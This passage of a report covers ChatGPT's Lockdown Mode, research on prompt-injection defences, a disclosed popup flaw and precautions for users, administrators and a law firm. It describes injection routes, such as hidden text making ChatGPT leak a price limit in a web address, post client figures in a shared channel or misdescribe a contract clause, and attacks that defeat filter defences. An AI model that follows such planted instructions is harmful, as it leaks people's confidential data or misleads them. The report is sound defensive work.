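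The same caution applies to the defences. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve earlier ones, which mostly relied on filters or on the model itself, also looked strong against fixed attacks until other researchers designed attacks for each defence and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Defences that restrict actions have had less of this testing, but the early results are encouraging. Narisetty and colleagues tried a tailored attack on Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the fixed attacks did. This is weak evidence because they used only a small model and one type of attack, but Ma and colleagues also found that defences of this kind generally held up better than filters.

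OpenAI's pages about Lockdown Mode don't include comparable figures for how many attacks it stops or how many tasks ChatGPT can no longer complete, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its trade-off between security and usefulness is better than CaMeL's.

### Would these designs have stopped the popup?

CaMeL would probably not have stopped the popup by itself. Its protection depends on separating trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and it treats the user's request as trusted. Check Point's attack could begin with a malicious prompt, and if the user pasted it in, CaMeL would treat the attacker's words as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of systems that label data by its source. The custom GPT in Check Point's demonstration raises a similar problem, because its creator supplies instructions that ChatGPT is supposed to follow.

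CaMeL also checks the actions a model takes through its tools, such as sending an email. The popup opened later, when the user's device ran a page that ChatGPT had written. To catch the popup, a designer would have to treat displaying a page as an action that needs checking.

The principle proposed by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues does cover this case. They write that an agent's output should not create risks after it leaves the agent, and give the example of a link that carries sensitive information. A web page that can run code and open windows can do much more than a link, so a designer following the principle would have had to restrict the preview as well as the model.

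## What should people who rely on Lockdown Mode do?

Users don't need to do anything about the published flaw, because OpenAI fixed it on its own servers in September. People who rely on Lockdown Mode should still check that it is on before they enter anything sensitive, and be careful with custom GPTs and shared chats from strangers. Some documents shouldn't be put into ChatGPT even with the setting on.

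Duggan writes that neither OpenAI nor Check Point has published formal guidance for customers beyond the fix. OpenAI does have general instructions for using Lockdown Mode, and Check Point has given organisations broad advice. Most of the precautions against these particular attacks are inferences, either Duggan's or this report's, from how the attacks worked.

### Who is the setting for?

OpenAI's help page recommends Lockdown Mode for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection from data theft through prompt injection. Dane Stuckey's post, which Willison quotes, also recommends it for people whose identity or job puts them at higher risk.

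The accountant from the earlier example qualifies because of her clients' tax records, even though she is not a prominent target. A student who uses ChatGPT to revise for a history exam probably doesn't qualify, and would lose live search and web images for little benefit.

Some people need Lockdown Mode only occasionally. In its June note, OpenAI says the setting is also for "moments when users are willing to trade elements of product functionality" for stricter protection.

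### Personal accounts

To turn on Lockdown Mode, the user opens Settings, selects Security, switches it on under Advanced security and confirms. The wording may vary, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* called the menu "Safety and security" in June. The steps are the same for business accounts that customers set up themselves, so a small firm on that plan may depend on each employee to turn the setting on.

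A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat without affecting others. On the web, she selects the "LOCKDOWN MODE" label in the message box, then "Turn off for this chat". The chat's options menu also lets her turn the setting off or back on for that chat.

This is convenient, but it makes mistakes easy. Suppose the accountant turns Lockdown Mode off in a chat on Monday to look up this year's tax rates, then pastes a client's income into the same chat on Thursday. Her account settings still show Lockdown Mode as on, but it is off in that chat. She should check the chat itself before entering anything sensitive.

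Looking up the tax rates in a separate chat would be safer. But Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, which could carry details about her client into the unprotected chat. So if she regularly switches between the two kinds of chat, she should consider turning memory off as well, though OpenAI doesn't give this advice.

People who use Developer Mode have another reason to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reported in June that Developer Mode could not run alongside Lockdown Mode, which may still be true.

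### Managed workspaces

In an organisation's workspace, an administrator creates a custom role, designates it as a Lockdown Mode role, and assigns people or groups to it. A hospital, for example, could assign its executives and finance team and leave everyone else on ordinary ChatGPT.

The Lockdown Mode role's restrictions override permissions granted by a member's other roles. To restore a capability the role limits, the workspace owner has to remove the member from it. She could then lose all the role's other protections, so it helps to work out what each group needs before assigning the role.

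The role does not automatically disable every connected app, so OpenAI recommends that administrators enable only the trusted apps and actions that members need. An administrator who assigns the role without reviewing the apps may leave open an attack route that people assume is closed.

Connecting an app to ChatGPT does not give people access to files they couldn't already open. If a junior employee can't see the payroll folder in the company's file storage, she can't reach it through ChatGPT either. Tightening permissions in the storage system therefore limits what an attacker could steal through her account.

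It is unclear whether members of a managed workspace can turn the setting off for one chat, because OpenAI lists the steps for doing so under personal and self-serve accounts. An administrator can check by trying it from a member's account.

### How risky is each app action?

OpenAI divides app actions into high and medium risk, with no low-risk category. It doesn't give examples, so the ones below are illustrations.

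| Action | OpenAI's level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write action whose result an outsider might see | High | ChatGPT posts in a project channel that includes a contractor from another company |
| Write action visible only to trusted people | Medium | ChatGPT saves a note in a folder that only three partners can open |
| Read action in a trusted app | Medium, but lower than writing | ChatGPT looks up a contract in the firm's file storage |

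In the first example, a hidden instruction could make ChatGPT post a client's figures in the channel, where the contractor would read them. This could happen even with the messaging app working normally. OpenAI therefore advises against write actions, even in trusted apps, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result.

The partners' folder is safer, but only while its membership stays the same. If someone later invites an outside adviser, the same action becomes high risk without any change in ChatGPT. Administrators should review these permissions when they set up the role and again whenever the membership changes.

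Reading a file in a trusted app is less likely to leak data because it doesn't post anything. But it brings confidential material into the conversation, where an attacker might extract it by another route. Reading is more dangerous when the same person also has access to a risky write action, because one instruction could trigger both.

OpenAI rates any action in an untrusted app, including reading, as high risk. This makes sense because even a search sends the query to the company that runs the app. For trusted sources, an administrator can sometimes provide an index, which ChatGPT searches without contacting the outside service each time. OpenAI rates this as medium risk, since the index can still expose sensitive information.

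Some Enterprise and Edu administrators can review app activity through OpenAI's compliance records. These records could help them notice an unexpected post or file change, but probably not a leak like the popup one, which did not involve a connected app.

### Precautions against the disclosed attacks

Duggan advises care with custom GPTs from unknown authors, especially in the desktop app. One reason is the popup flaw, and another is Check Point Research's finding that a malicious GPT could exploit the code-execution flaw it described in March. Users can't tell much about who wrote a GPT's instructions from a polished description. For confidential work, it is safer to use ordinary ChatGPT or a GPT that a colleague built.

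Duggan says people should not treat a shared conversation as a safe document or click anything in one they did not make. Not clicking would have blocked the browser version of the popup attack, but not the version of the separate account takeover in which the preview opened automatically.

Users can also open a stranger's shared chat in a private browser window without signing in. The takeover could reach private conversations only if the victim was signed in, so this would have protected those conversations. It would not make a downloaded file safe. A user who needs only the text can ask the sender to paste it into an email instead of opening the chat.

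Duggan also recommends being wary of any window that asks for an update or a login. A fake one could show ChatGPT's real icon, so looking closely is not a reliable check. Users should close the window and open ChatGPT the usual way. If an update is available, they can get it from OpenAI's website or their device's app store.

Anyone who has typed a password into a suspicious window should change that password, starting from ChatGPT's real website. They can then check the Active Sessions page in ChatGPT's security settings, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine, can show the device or browser, approximate location and sign-in time for each session. An unfamiliar device would be a strong warning sign, though silent theft of messages would leave no entry there.

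### Advice for organisations

Check Point gave broader advice, urging organisations to consider the applications, connectors and other components around a model as well as the model itself, according to TechRadar. In Denmark, the company's Balder Borup gave businesses similar advice and added that they should consider what information employees may share, according to Allan. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, written after the earlier code-execution flaw, advises treating AI systems as "full computing environments" and securing them accordingly.

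Following this advice doesn't require buying a security product. A small company could start by asking its staff which AI tools they use, what they put into them, and which custom GPTs they have found helpful. It may find that the employee who does the most sensitive work uses a personal account, which the company's Lockdown Mode role doesn't cover.

Allan also suggests telling employees whom to contact if an AI tool behaves suspiciously. An employee's report of a strange update window may be the company's only warning.

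Duggan recommends that organisations record Lockdown Mode as "a risk reduction, not a guarantee". If a client asks how a company protects its data and the company replies "ChatGPT cannot send your data out", it is promising more than OpenAI does.

Large customers can also question OpenAI directly, in line with the section of *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* headed "Make the vendor prove it". They could ask whether Lockdown Mode places its own limits on HTML previews, and whether new features stay off in Lockdown Mode until OpenAI has checked them.

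### A law firm with a confidential contract

Suppose a law firm represents a company that wants to buy a chain of bakeries. The seller's lawyers send a 60-page draft contract, and a junior lawyer at the firm wants ChatGPT to list the clauses that favour the seller. She uses the firm's managed workspace, where she has a Lockdown Mode role.

The seller already has the confidential draft, so the information most worth hiding from them is what the lawyer might type beside it, such as the highest price her client will pay. She should also treat the draft as untrusted text, because it comes from the other side in a negotiation.

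| Risk | Effect of Lockdown Mode | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes ChatGPT send the price limit out in a web address | Blocks live browsing, so this route should fail | Leave the price limit out of the chat as well |
| Hidden text makes ChatGPT call a harmful clause standard | None | Have a lawyer read the contract |
| ChatGPT posts its notes where the seller can see them | Depends on which app actions the administrator allowed | Disable write actions in shared spaces |
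| Memory brings details of the deal into another client's chat | None | Turn memory off |
| The lawyer shares the chat with the wrong person | None | Restrict sharing |
| An unknown flaw exposes the conversation | May not help | Keep out anything the firm could not afford to leak |

The second risk, a misleading summary, is easy to overlook because no data leaks. A seller could benefit more from misleading the lawyer than from stealing her summary. She can use ChatGPT's list to decide what to read first, but she still has to read the rest. Since Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached pages, she should also check elsewhere whether any law ChatGPT cites is current.

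Before it considers security settings, the firm has to settle whether it may give the contract to OpenAI at all. Lawyers' duties of confidentiality vary between countries, and the client or a confidentiality agreement may impose stricter terms. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect these obligations. It also doesn't change whether OpenAI may use the conversation for training, so the firm needs to check its data controls and its contract with OpenAI separately.

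Even with permission, the contract should stay out of the chat if the review would require turning off Lockdown Mode, using a stranger's contract-review GPT, or moving to a personal account. It should also stay out if a single leak would do irreversible damage. For example, if the buyer is a listed company and the deal is still secret, the names alone could move its share price.

Duggan goes further and advises people to keep "truly sensitive material" out of any chat where they can't account for every feature that displays content. Taken literally, this would rule out ChatGPT for such material, because customers can't see how all its features work. This advice is reasonable for the secret takeover but too strict for most contracts.

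For a less sensitive deal, the lawyer could replace the names, addresses and prices with placeholders and upload only the clauses she has questions about. ChatGPT can usually explain a limit on liability without knowing the parties' names. She would have to delete the details from the file, including its comments and tracked changes, because text under a black box may still be readable. An unusual clause might still identify the deal to someone who knows the industry, but a leak would reveal much less than the full contract.
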